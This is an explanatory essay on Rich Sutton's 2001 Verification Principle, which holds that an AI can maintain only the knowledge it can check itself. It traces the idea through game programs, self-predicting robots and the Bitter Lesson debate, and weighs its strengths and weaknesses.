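# Rich Sutton's "Verification, the Key to AI" (2001)

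## The essay and its argument

*Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) is a one-page essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. A machine that holds a great deal of knowledge will hold some that is wrong. Sutton argued that the machine has to find these errors itself, and that AI systems would stay small and fragile until they could. The essay has found new readers since AI companies began training language models on problems whose answers a program can check.

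In 2001 Sutton worked at AT&T's Shannon Labs in New Jersey. According to the biography in his *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality with Reinforcement Learning*, he had written the original paper on temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one. He had also written the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* with Andrew Barto. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto received the 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of the field.

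The essay, which Sutton finished on 15 November, grew out of two notes he wrote the same week. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, the note of 12 November, Sutton (2001) complained that AI had neglected its main objective of making systems responsible for their own decisions and organisation. Researchers praised programs that worked well because a designer had found a clever solution to one particular problem. Sutton granted that this might be good engineering, but he thought a system that relies on manual tuning cannot grow past "what can be held in the heads of a few programmers". He then asked whether people or the machine should keep the machine's knowledge correct. On 14 November, in *Verification*, Sutton (2001) answered that the machine should, and considered what checking would involve. In the essay, finished the next day, he condensed this answer into a principle.

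"An AI system can create and maintain knowledge," Sutton wrote, "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself." He called this the Verification Principle. His reasons come to three steps, though he did not number them:

1. If a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, some person has to judge that and make the changes.
2. Rules that people write by hand interact in ways nobody foresaw, and the trouble gets worse as the rules multiply.
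3. So a system that people maintain will stay brittle, and it can grow no larger than what people can monitor and understand.

Sutton concluded that as long as people have to find the errors, "we will never be able to build really large knowledge systems".

Sutton used early chess programs to illustrate the trouble with hand-written rules. Many of them, he wrote, contained rules about what kind of move to make in what kind of position. The programs needed constant repair because there are so many kinds of position and each new rule had unintended effects on the old ones. They lost out to programs built on search, which generate many possible moves and compare where they lead.

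The history of one chess program partly supports Sutton's argument. Students at Northwestern University began the program, called Chess, in 1968, and it dominated the computer tournaments of the 1970s. Its early versions considered only a few moves, chosen by a plausible-move generator. Two of its programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, wrote of the last of these versions, "In terms of organization, Chess 3.6 was a mess" (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*). They found it hard to change the evaluation function, which scores how good a position is, and hard even to find it in the listing. In 1973 they started again with a search that looked at every legal move, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", and within months won that year's championship.

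Chess 3.6 already used search, and the 3.x versions had won three championships in a row. Some of its problems came from ordinary bad organisation, which the rewrite fixed by splitting the program into separate modules. This helped people maintain the program but didn't shift any of that work to the machine.

Sutton worries about interactions between rules because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs and 10,000 rules make about 50 million. Most of those pairs will never be used together, but nobody can predict which ones will, because in his note of 12 November Sutton asked for knowledge that a machine can combine flexibly, for purposes its creators did not have in mind.

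This is also the best reading of the saying that he set on its own line in the essay, quoted without a source: "Never program anything bigger than your head". The programmer and essayist Paul Graham describes the experience behind it in *Holding a Program in One's Head*. Someone who has a whole program in mind can change it at will, but after a few months away may need days to understand it again. As advice about software in general, the saying is wrong. Operating systems such as Windows and Linux can run past ten million lines, and teams build them by dividing them into parts with narrow, agreed connections, so that nobody needs to have the whole in mind. General knowledge about the world is much harder to divide this way, because a fact about string may matter to a question about birds.

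In another well-known line, Sutton wrote that large hand-built databases contain statements such as "Birds have wings", but the systems that store them have no way of verifying them. He objected that if someone had entered a false statement instead, the database would have stored it in the same way, and only another person could have corrected it.

### Three levels of checking in a game program

Sutton thought that every program that works by search verifies something, so some machines in 2001 already did. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue chose its own moves by searching through possible continuations at about 200 million positions a second. It could use the resulting tree of moves and replies to verify that a given move led to a good position.

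Deep Blue's search showed that a move was best on the assumption that both *E* and *T* were right, where *E*(*s*) is the evaluation function's score for a position *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the position that follows when a player makes move *a*. A program that looks one move ahead picks the move with the highest *E*(*T*(*s*, *a*)), and a program that looks further also accounts for the opponent's best replies. Neither search gives any evidence about whether *E* and *T* are right. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it had to stop early and rely on *E*, which people had tuned. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, listed a complex evaluation function among the reasons for the machine's success. If the designers had overrated some feature of a position, the search would have favoured moves that led to it without revealing the error.

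A search that reaches the end of the game avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won. The checkers program Chinook came close. Its database held the exact result of all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces, so it didn't need to estimate when its search reached one of them. Chess and backgammon are too big for that, so the evaluation function has to get better, which raises the question of who improves it.

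In backgammon the program did. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that became an evaluation function by playing against itself. It starts with random weights and makes the moves for both sides. After each move it has a new prediction, *Y*(*t*+1), of how the game will end, and the learning rule shifts the weights *w* so that the previous prediction would have been closer to it:

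*w*(*t*+1) − *w*(*t*) = α [*Y*(*t*+1) − *Y*(*t*)] Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*(*k*), with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *t*

Here α sets the size of the step, and ∇*Y*(*k*) is the change in the weights that would most raise the prediction at move *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back in the game a correction reaches. When the game ends, the actual result replaces *Y*(*t*+1), so the procedure checks the predictions against a real outcome instead of only making them consistent with one another.

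After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, the network played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and the resulting program played better than every previous backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Sutton praised TD-Gammon because it "does assess and improve its own scoring function", though he was not neutral, since the learning method was his own. In the best versions, human experts had still chosen some of the input features, and self-play determined how much each of them counted.

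That leaves *T*, the program's world model, or its knowledge of what happens when it acts. In chess, a programmer can safely enter this knowledge by hand, because there are few kinds of legal moves and their consequences can be entered once and correctly. Sutton was concerned with planning outside games, which involves questions such as "If I take the bagel to Leslie's office, will she be there?" A planner might compare every route to the office and choose the quickest, but the plan could still fail if someone had wrongly entered that Leslie is always in. Sutton wrote that nearly all planners of the time took such entries as given, although they might make up most of what the system knew.

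DeepMind, the AI company that Google owns, later built programs that dealt with the evaluation function and the world model in turn. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which received the rules of a game and nothing else about how to play it. Its network takes a position and produces a set of move preferences **p** and a predicted result *v*. A search guided by the network then produces better move preferences π, and the rules supply the final result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training reduces the quantity

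(*z* − *v*)² − π · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

so that the predicted result moves towards the real one and the network's preferences move towards those of the search. (The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small.) AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-made evaluation features, after four hours of training, and then played it 100 times without a loss, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It did so while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. In a longer match of 1,000 games, The Next Web (2018) reported, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

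People had refined the evaluation functions in chess programs for decades, but DeepMind's program, which tested its own evaluation function against results, did better within a day. This is good evidence for Sutton's view of evaluation functions. The program's knowledge was narrow, though. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

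AlphaZero still relied on a world model supplied by people. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed that dependence too by introducing MuZero, a program that learns the model it plans with. One part of its network turns the board or screen into an internal state. A second takes that state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next state, and a third predicts the best move and the eventual outcome. During training, MuZero replays five-action stretches of past games and adjusts the network wherever its predictions differ from the rewards and results that followed or from the moves its search rated highest. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the human testers' score.

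This answers only part of Sutton's complaint. MuZero's model only has to predict reward, outcome and good moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its internal states to match the true state of the game, so anything that doesn't affect the score can be missing or wrong. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go, which they thought might be because the model was less accurate. They also built the model to predict one definite next state for each action and left chance events for later work, so it does not cover a case like Leslie, who may or may not be in. People still supplied the final standard in each of these programs by deciding what counts as a win or a point.

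### Where the argument is weak

Sutton wrote as though either the machine checks itself or a person checks it, but a second program could also do the checking, or users could tolerate some errors, as users of most software do. Finding a fault is also not the same as fixing it, and Sutton was careful to say only that an AI that can assess itself "may be able to make the modifications itself".

A larger difficulty is that the principle covers both creating and maintaining knowledge, but nearly all of the argument is about maintaining it, where errors appear, rules conflict, and people have to fix them. This does not show that a machine must be able to check knowledge in order to acquire it. Neurogammon learned to evaluate backgammon positions from expert games, had no way to find out whether the experts were right, and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. People had verified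 this knowledge when they learned to play well, but the machine acquired it without verifying it, which should be impossible under the principle.

The words "only to the extent" make the principle a claim of degree, so one unverified but useful piece of knowledge does not refute it. Read this way, it predicts that a system that can check more of what it knows will end up knowing more, or knowing it better. Comparing Tesauro's two programs comes close to a test of this, and he designed TD-Gammon partly to make the comparison. Given the same hand-made features, the network that learned from the results of its own games far outplayed the one that learned from experts. Tesauro also noted that imitation is limited because a program trained on experts' games picks up their mistakes, and backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. The comparison does not perfectly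 isolate the effect of verification, because self-play also supplies as many games as needed, while the supply of recorded expert games is limited.

A claim of degree is harder to refute but weaker than what Sutton went on to say. It does not imply that people will "never" build a really large knowledge system by hand, or that such a system will always be brittle. People created Deep Blue's evaluation function, and the machine could not assess it, but it was good enough to beat Kasparov. Language models are the plainest counterexample on size, because they pick up an enormous amount from human-written text without checking it. I have more trust in the modest version, in which unverified knowledge can be large and useful but its errors stay until something outside the system finds them.

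### The case for Cyc

Sutton named Cyc as the opposite of what he wanted. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning* describes it as the first large-scale attempt to catalogue common sense. People enter facts and rules in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. Expert systems have the same design, but they use rules taken from human specialists, while Cyc's subject is everything an ordinary person knows. In his note of 14 November, Sutton objected that such projects welcome human upkeep and build tools to make it easier. He added that their contributors struggle to use the same terms with the same meanings, and that more cases always seem to fall outside the categories than fit them.

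Lenat made a serious argument for working this way in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Under what he called the Knowledge Principle, a program that performs a complex task well "must know a great deal about the world in which it operates". He added that a program in an unexpected situation needs general knowledge to fall back on and distant knowledge to draw analogies from. He expected a qualitative change once a system passed a certain threshold of knowledge. If he is right, a machine that starts with nothing and checks each item as it goes may never get far enough to be useful, and typing in the first few million facts is a sensible way to begin.

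In *Common Sense*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that every normal child learns millions of fragments of knowledge that people regard as obvious, such as that you can pull a thing with a string but cannot push it with one. A robot could test some of these in a minute. It would have to take others on trust, as people do. Most people who know that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, for example, have never verified it.

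Sutton's wording allows this, because the principle requires only that a system *be able* to verify what it knows. Someone who doubts the fact about Springfield can look it up or go there, but a database with no senses and no way to act can do neither, however many facts it holds.

A system like Cyc can do one kind of checking that Sutton's essay passes over. When people write knowledge in formal logic, a program can search it for contradictions without their help. If three entries state that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins do not fly, the program can detect that they conflict. Sutton's standard is one of degree ("only to the extent"), so this ability earns such a system some credit. But the program cannot tell from the contradiction which entry is wrong, so a person still has to decide. It also misses errors that contradict no other entry, such as a claim that birds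 have wheels in a database that classifies wheels as a kind of limb.

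## What it takes for a machine to check what it knows

Sutton wanted machines to compare what they know with what happens when they act on it, whereas a search for contradictions only compares the entries in a database with each other. His essay never defines "verify", so the best guide to what he meant is *Verification*, the note he wrote the day before.

In the note, Sutton distinguished between a statement, the routine that carries it out, and the test of whether the routine succeeded.

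| Statement | Routine | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" | Find the stairs, open doors, go down | Is this the lunchroom? |
| "This is a doorway" | Drive through it | Did the robot get through? |
| "This is a chair" | Try to sit on it | Did sitting work? |

A system can verify a piece of knowledge, in this sense, if it can carry out a routine that depends on the knowledge and measure the result without a person's judgment. Sutton wrote of knowledge that the machine "has gained or been given", so even something a person typed in can qualify if the machine can test it.

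The essay uses the word more loosely. There Sutton also counted Deep Blue's search, which takes place entirely inside the machine.

### Why grounding is not yet verification

Grounding means tying a piece of knowledge to sensations and actions. Sutton thought that the robots of 2001 had plenty of grounded knowledge but could verify almost none of it. They used cameras to recognise doors and hallways, and used this information to decide where to go. But if a robot identified something as a doorway and could not pass through it, the robot did not detect the failure or use it to recognise doorways better, so people had to do both.

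In the chair example, a detector that responds to chairs in a camera image is grounded, but someone still has to say which of its detections were right. A machine that also has a routine for sitting can measure how well the sitting went and correct the detector on its own. Sutton thought this step was fairly easy once the grounding was in place, because it only required attaching suitable tests and stopping conditions to routines the machine already had.

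The test also changes what the machine learns. By the end of the example, Sutton was writing about a recogniser for a "sittable thing" rather than a chair. The sitting test accepts a low wall and rejects a doll's chair. He accepted this, and wrote that the tests specify what the original statement "really means in detail". The lunchroom is harder to test for, because a robot needs a lunchroom recogniser to tell whether it has arrived, and that recogniser could be as unreliable as the doorway detector. Ultimately, the tests have to depend on things the machine can measure directly, such as pressure or whether its wheels are turning.

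A short statement can need a long check. "There is a book on the table" takes a moment to type, but to verify it a robot needs predictions of what it should see and feel as it picks the book up. A planner can represent the lunchroom as one floor down without accounting for a closed stairway or a person coming the other way, but the routine that tests this has to handle both. Sutton concluded that adding unverified knowledge is incomparably easier than adding the means to check it, which helps explain why builders of knowledge systems kept leaving those means out.

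Some checks are easy to describe but slow to carry out. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

### Two other kinds of verification

Sutton's verification principle is about what a machine can build and keep correct. The logical positivists, a philosophical movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, had a verification principle about meaning. They held that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it. Sutton's principle doesn't make that claim, since a database can store "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" unverified and the sentence still means something to everyone who reads it.

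The two ideas are related, though, and Sutton knew it. He had written in 2000 that predictions have a "clear, mechanically determinable meaning", and his April 2001 draft *Subjective Knowledge* ends with a list of things to add that includes "Relate to logical positivism". Critics objected that no experience counts for or against the positivists' principle, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Sutton's principle avoids this problem because it is a claim about what machines can do, which experience with machines can support or refute.

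In software engineering, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, which test runs with a robot could not do. But it doesn't check whether the specification itself is right. Engineers could prove that a navigation program always finds the shortest route on its map, and a robot using it could still drive into a wall that was built last week and isn't on the map. Sutton wanted the machine itself to find such errors and to keep finding them while it works.

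### Knowledge as prediction

Sutton had already proposed a form for knowledge that a machine could test. In *Mind Is About Conditional Predictions* (2000), Sutton suggested that much or most of what people know consists of predictions that depend on three things: the state in which someone makes the prediction, a way of behaving, and an outcome at which the prediction ends. In "It takes half an hour to drive to work", the state is being at home, the behaviour is driving to work, and the outcome is arriving. A machine can check this prediction by driving to work and timing the trip. In a later talk, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton shortened the idea to "to know is to predict experience", where experience means an agent's own sensations and actions.

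Predicting an outcome lets the machine leave out detail. Suppose it is 12:00 and a bus is certain to come by 1:00. In Sutton's form, the machine can wait until 1:00 and predict that the bus will have come, or wait for the bus and predict that the clock will read 1:00 or earlier. If the machine instead gave the bus a one-in-six chance of arriving in each ten-minute interval, a planner that treated the intervals as independent would calculate a (5/6)⁶ chance, or about one in three, that no bus comes.

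These two versions differ as tests, though Sutton treated them as interchangeable. If the service has been cancelled, a machine that waits until 1:00 can detect its error, but it never will if it waits for the bus before scoring its prediction.

Waiting for an outcome is also slow, and temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, allows a system to learn on the way. Let *V*(*s*) be the predicted time remaining in situation *s*, and let *c* be the time that passes before the next situation *s*′. The temporal-difference error is

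δ = *c* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 30 minutes. After 10 minutes, traffic is heavy and she expects to need 25 more. The error in her original prediction is 10 + 25 − 30 = +5 minutes, so she should raise it. She arrives 26 minutes later, with no time remaining, so the error in her second prediction is 26 + 0 − 25 = +1 minute. The two errors add up to 6 minutes, the difference between the actual 36-minute trip and her original prediction.

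Only her actual arrival time can show whether the prediction was right. In the earlier correction, the 10 minutes had been measured, but the 25 minutes were another prediction. If the jam had cleared and she had arrived after 28 minutes, the same +5 would have raised the original prediction when it should have been lowered. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, describe the temporal-difference error as a biased estimate because it depends on the predictions that the system is trying to improve.

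The method still works because information from the arrival spreads back to earlier predictions over repeated trips. If the driver corrects each prediction by half its error, one 36-minute trip moves the first prediction from 30 to 32.5 minutes and the second from 25 to 25.5. An identical trip the next day moves the first to 34, and over many such trips they settle at 36 and 26.

### Robots that check their own predictions

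Ten years after the essay, Sutton and others at the University of Alberta tried the proposal on a robot called the Critterbot. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, divided its knowledge among many small learners, which they called demons. Each demon learns to predict one quantity,

*G* = *r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*T*) + *z*(*T*)

where *r* is a signal that the robot adds up at every step, *T* is the step at which the wait ends, and *z* is a final value that it adds then. The designer of a demon also chooses the way of behaving that the prediction assumes. To predict the time to an obstacle, for example, they had the demon assume that the robot drives forward, set *r* to 1 and *z* to 0, and ended the wait when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. *G* is then the number of steps to the obstacle, and the robot can count them itself.

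In another test, a demon learned on carpet to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The researchers then suspended the robot in the air, and later put it on a wooden floor. Each time, the predictions became wrong and the demon corrected them from the new stopping times. This is a small but clear example of what Sutton meant by maintaining knowledge, since nobody had to tell the robot that the surface had changed.

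Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. Eight of them each learned to turn the robot to maximise a different sensor reading, all from the same 100,000 steps of random spinning. Learning one of these skills by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so with more demons, learning from shared experience could save a great deal of time.

A robot can learn about many ways of behaving at once, but it can follow only one at a time, and following it to the end is the direct way to check a prediction about it. To measure how good the eight skills were, the researchers had to interrupt the learning and let each demon control the robot for 250 steps, 30 times. One full round of tests took 60,000 steps, or about 100 minutes.

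Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, avoided this problem by predicting only what would happen under the robot's current behaviour. "Nexting" is a psychologists' term for continually predicting what will happen to you next. Their robot, the Critterbot, followed the walls of a wooden pen about two metres across and made 2,160 predictions in parallel about its sensors and internal signals, looking roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds ahead. It updated all of them ten times a second, and each update took 55 of the 100 milliseconds available.

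The robot learned most of this within 30 minutes. For instance, it learned to predict how its light sensor's reading would rise and fall as it passed a lamp. Modayil and colleagues compared these light predictions with the best ones that could be computed afterwards from the whole recording, using the same features of the sensor data. By the end of the run, after 3 hours and 20 minutes, the robot's predictions were almost as accurate. Even the best predictions had some error, because the features left out relevant information.

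These experiments show that a machine can check thousands of small predictions without help. A concept like "doorway" takes many more steps. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) works out those steps in a thought experiment that began as a collaboration with Sutton. An imaginary robot first predicts whether it will feel something if it extends its finger. It then predicts whether it could turn and touch something, and how far it would have to roll first. A wall is something the robot can roll alongside and still turn and touch, and a room has walls within reach in four directions. In a doorway, the robot predicts that it would soon touch something on its left or right, and that rolling forward would soon bring it into a room.

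If such a robot rolled forward and met a locked door, its prediction about reaching a room would fail, and it could learn from the failure. Sutton had complained that robots could not do this. But Ring chose every prediction by hand and assumed a perfect learning system with all the experience it needed. He wrote that how a machine should decide what to predict was still an open question. Sutton has since proposed a more complete agent design called Oak, but The Decoder reports him as saying that it remains out of reach until algorithms can keep learning without forgetting what they have already learned.

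### Accurate predictions can be useless

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, compared two predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One rose and fell before the angle did. The other just followed the current angle, so it predicted nothing, yet it had the smaller error both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. A copy of a signal is nearly right whenever the signal changes slowly, but it is wrong when a warning would be useful.

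Such a mistake can spread to other knowledge. Kearney and colleagues put a simulated agent in a walled pen in the video game Minecraft and trained it to predict whether it could touch something in front of it. One version of the prediction used the camera image. The other used a single input that never changed, so it could predict a touch only when the agent was already touching the wall. This second version was useless, yet it scored better on a standard measure of learning error. The researchers then used each version to train predictions of what the agent would touch if it turned left or right. The predictions built on the useless version were badly wrong, and one of them predicted a wall on the agent's left even as the agent turned away from it. The difference barely showed in the error measure. The researchers could see it only because the pen was simple enough for them to work out the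 right answers.

They proposed looking at the learning process as well as the error. If a system gives an input a large weight and has mostly stopped adjusting that weight, the input is probably relevant to the prediction. This measure separated the good predictions from the bad, but they tested it in only one small room, and relevant inputs do not guarantee a useful prediction.

The Verification Principle withstands this objection because it holds that verification is necessary for knowledge, not that it is sufficient. But the result is a reason not to treat just any low error as success. A test has to fit the purpose of the knowledge, as trying to sit on a chair does, and people chose the purposes in these experiments. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had only suggested how a robot would use what its demons learned.

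In *Making Meaning* (2019), Kearney and Oxton raised a related difficulty. A prediction about what will happen if the robot turns left concerns one robot's experience and lacks the generality that a concept such as "wall" needs. They concluded that predictions have no meaning on their own but might gain it as parts of a larger model of the environment.

### History, mathematics and other people's word

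Some knowledge is hard to express as a prediction about one's own experience. Ring defends the boldest form of the idea, that all knowledge reduces to such predictions. He treats "My keys are in my pocket" as a prediction of what he will feel if he puts his hand there. This works well for keys, but for historical and mathematical facts he says only that a similar treatment is "not inconceivable", and he leaves open whether the approach has limits.

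A claim about ancient Rome would still be true if every record of Rome burned, so it is not the same as a prediction about what one would find in books and archives, which is the obvious way to treat history. In 2000 Sutton wrote of "much if not most of our knowledge". In a later list of principles he extended the idea to "all world knowledge", but added that softer versions without "all" would still be interesting. Cases like history make the softer versions much easier to defend.

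Mathematics is less of a problem for the Verification Principle than for Sutton's theory that knowledge is prediction. A computer can check that 8,191 is prime by trying to divide it, without sensors or experience of the world. The principle requires some reliable test, and checking a prediction about sensations is only one kind. Someone can therefore accept the principle and reject the theory.

Testimony, or knowledge that people take from others, is a more serious problem. People learn their own dates of birth this way, and can check them only against documents that other people wrote. Sutton requires only that a check be possible, but this only partly answers the problem, because some checks just compare one person's word with another's, as when someone looks up the capital of Illinois. If that counts as verification, a database could do much the same by consulting a second database.

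A machine can, however, test its sources. If it checks a bus timetable against 100 arrivals and finds the timetable right 95 times, its own experience gives it good reason to rely on the timetable for a route it has never taken. It still can't tell whether the entry for that route is wrong until it goes to the stop and waits. The principle is therefore most convincing for knowledge that a machine acts on, because acting can reveal errors. Someone else usually has to check the many facts that a person or a machine only stores and passes on.

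## From the Verification Principle to the Bitter Lesson

Seventeen years after the verification essay, Sutton gave a different reason for distrusting knowledge that people build into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that in 70 years of AI research, the methods that had won out were general ones that make use of ever more computation, and he named two of them, search and learning.

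His evidence came from four fields. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Programs that combined search with an evaluation function learned through self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other features, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for. In each case, Sutton wrote, adding human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers who did it, but progress then levelled off, and he called the lesson bitter because the approach they favoured had lost.

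The argument depends on the falling price of computation. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a program eight times as efficient, and that the computation a researcher can afford doubles every two years. A rival program without the knowledge will match the first program's original performance after six years, because 2³ = 8. But if the knowledge still gives an eightfold advantage on the new machines, the first program will stay ahead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on built-in knowledge being a hindrance. He argued that researchers who work on it have less time for general methods, and that it complicates programs so that they make worse use of extra computation. He granted that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but said that in practice they tend to.

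### Two arguments against hand-built knowledge

| | *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) | *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from chess | Rules for choosing moves became unmanageable, while search could confirm its own choices | Search beat human chess knowledge once enough computation was available |
| Limit on hand-built knowledge | How much people can monitor and understand | It does not grow with the available computation |
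| What to build instead | Machines that can check what they know | Search and learning methods that keep improving with more computation |

In 2001 Sutton praised Deep Blue's search but pointed out that people had tuned its evaluation function. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he treated Deep Blue as a clear victory for search and mentioned only in passing that learning had played little part. The later essay does not state the Verification Principle or discuss how a machine might find its own errors.

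A system can satisfy the Bitter Lesson but fail the verification principle, or the reverse. A speech recogniser that learns from a huge collection of transcribed recordings fits the Bitter Lesson well, but if the transcribers made the same mistake throughout, it would learn the mistake and have no way to detect it. The Critterbot, in contrast, corrected its predictions when the floor changed, using the computing power of a laptop.

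### Does search need a verifier?

One way to connect the two arguments is to ask how computation produces improvement. Search and learning seem to need a way to tell better results from worse.

Suppose a program generates possible solutions to a problem, and each has an independent 1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of *N* solutions is right is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 63% for 100 solutions and over 99% for 500. With a reliable verifier, the program can pick out a right solution, so more computation makes it more likely to succeed. Without a verifier, it has to choose blindly, and its chance of being right stays at 1% however many solutions it generates. With a mediocre verifier that accepts every right solution and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted solutions will be wrong, however long the search. Learning also requires verification, since a program needs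 an error or a reward to determine which way to adjust.

This requirement is weaker than the Verification Principle, because the verifier could be a person. But a person takes 500 times as long to judge 500 solutions as to judge one, and doesn't get faster as computers do. So the human limit that Sutton described in 2001 could also stop a program from using more computation as he recommended in 2019. Written labels ease the problem, because a program can learn from the same labels many times.

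Sutton himself made most of the claims that connect the Verification Principle to the Bitter Lesson. In 2001 he wrote that successful verification occurs in all search-based AI systems. In a 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that the method that scales is to try things and find out what works, and that "no one has to tell you". But he did not present the Verification Principle as the reason search and learning scale in either source, so that step is a reader's inference, though a reasonable one.

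### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered the 2019 essay within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that successful learning systems had moved the human work elsewhere. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, chose the training procedure, and labelled the images. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human help.

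Brooks also thought Sutton had ignored the cost. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks, and chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a human brain runs on 20 watts. Brooks's "better lesson" was to count the total cost of a solution, including the human ingenuity it requires.

The points about cost and network design do not affect the 2001 essay's argument. The argument doesn't depend on cheap computation, and someone can design a network without having to check everything it later learns. The point about labels does bear on the argument, because the people who label the training images decide what counts as a right answer, and the machine has no independent way to check their labels.

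One of Brooks's examples supports what Sutton wrote in 2001. A network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and Brooks blamed the mistake on the network's lack of built-in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. Building it in might prevent this mistake, but the car would still need a person to discover the next one. A car that could check its own reading of the sign might discover the mistake itself by noticing that other drivers were stopping.

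### From a slogan to a theory of discovery

Sutton kept the Verification Principle in a list of slogans for AI research, which he revised in 2006 and posted on Twitter in April 2025. *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans* reproduces the list, which includes "Don't ask the agent to know what it can't verify". This slogan turns a claim about what machines can do into advice for researchers. The slogan before it is the same advice applied to goals, that researchers shouldn't ask an agent to achieve what it can't measure. Another is to avoid special cases, which is close to the Bitter Lesson. Sutton evidently held both ideas well before 2019, but he does not derive one from the other in the list.

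Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaZero. They criticised "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges a machine's answer during training before anyone has seen its consequences. They argued that this usually limits what the machine can achieve, because it cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They wanted rewards that measure what happens after the machine acts.

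People can still provide such rewards, which Silver and Sutton called "grounded". In one of their examples, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, but a user who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. The robots of 2001 had grounded knowledge but no way to check it. Grounded rewards provide a check because they measure whether an action worked.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, used verification to go far beyond human examples. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, which can check a proof without a person's judgment.

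Silver and Sutton also imagined training a machine on expert answers from earlier times. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Matching the experts more closely would never have exposed their errors. Tesauro had already seen this limit on imitation in backgammon. People had to run experiments to find those errors, though later learners could get the results from books.

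In 2026, Sutton developed the point into a general account of discovery in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He described three steps, in which a system tries many possibilities (variation), finds out which ones work (evaluation), and keeps the best (selective retention). Evolution and the scientific method both work this way, and he credited earlier writers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett, with seeing the importance of these steps.

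Generative AI learns from examples to produce similar text, images or video. Sutton said it has variation because it makes its choices partly at random. But its training gives it no way to evaluate its output while it is running, so it cannot select good new ideas. He concluded that its output may be novel because of the randomness, or good because of the data, but never both at the same time.

That conclusion is too strong. A network trained on many sums can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, and the answer is new to the network without being random. The same is true of DeepMind's AlphaFold, one of Sutton's own examples of a system that does discover things. It learned to predict protein shapes largely from shapes that scientists had already measured, and its predictions for other proteins can be both new and right.

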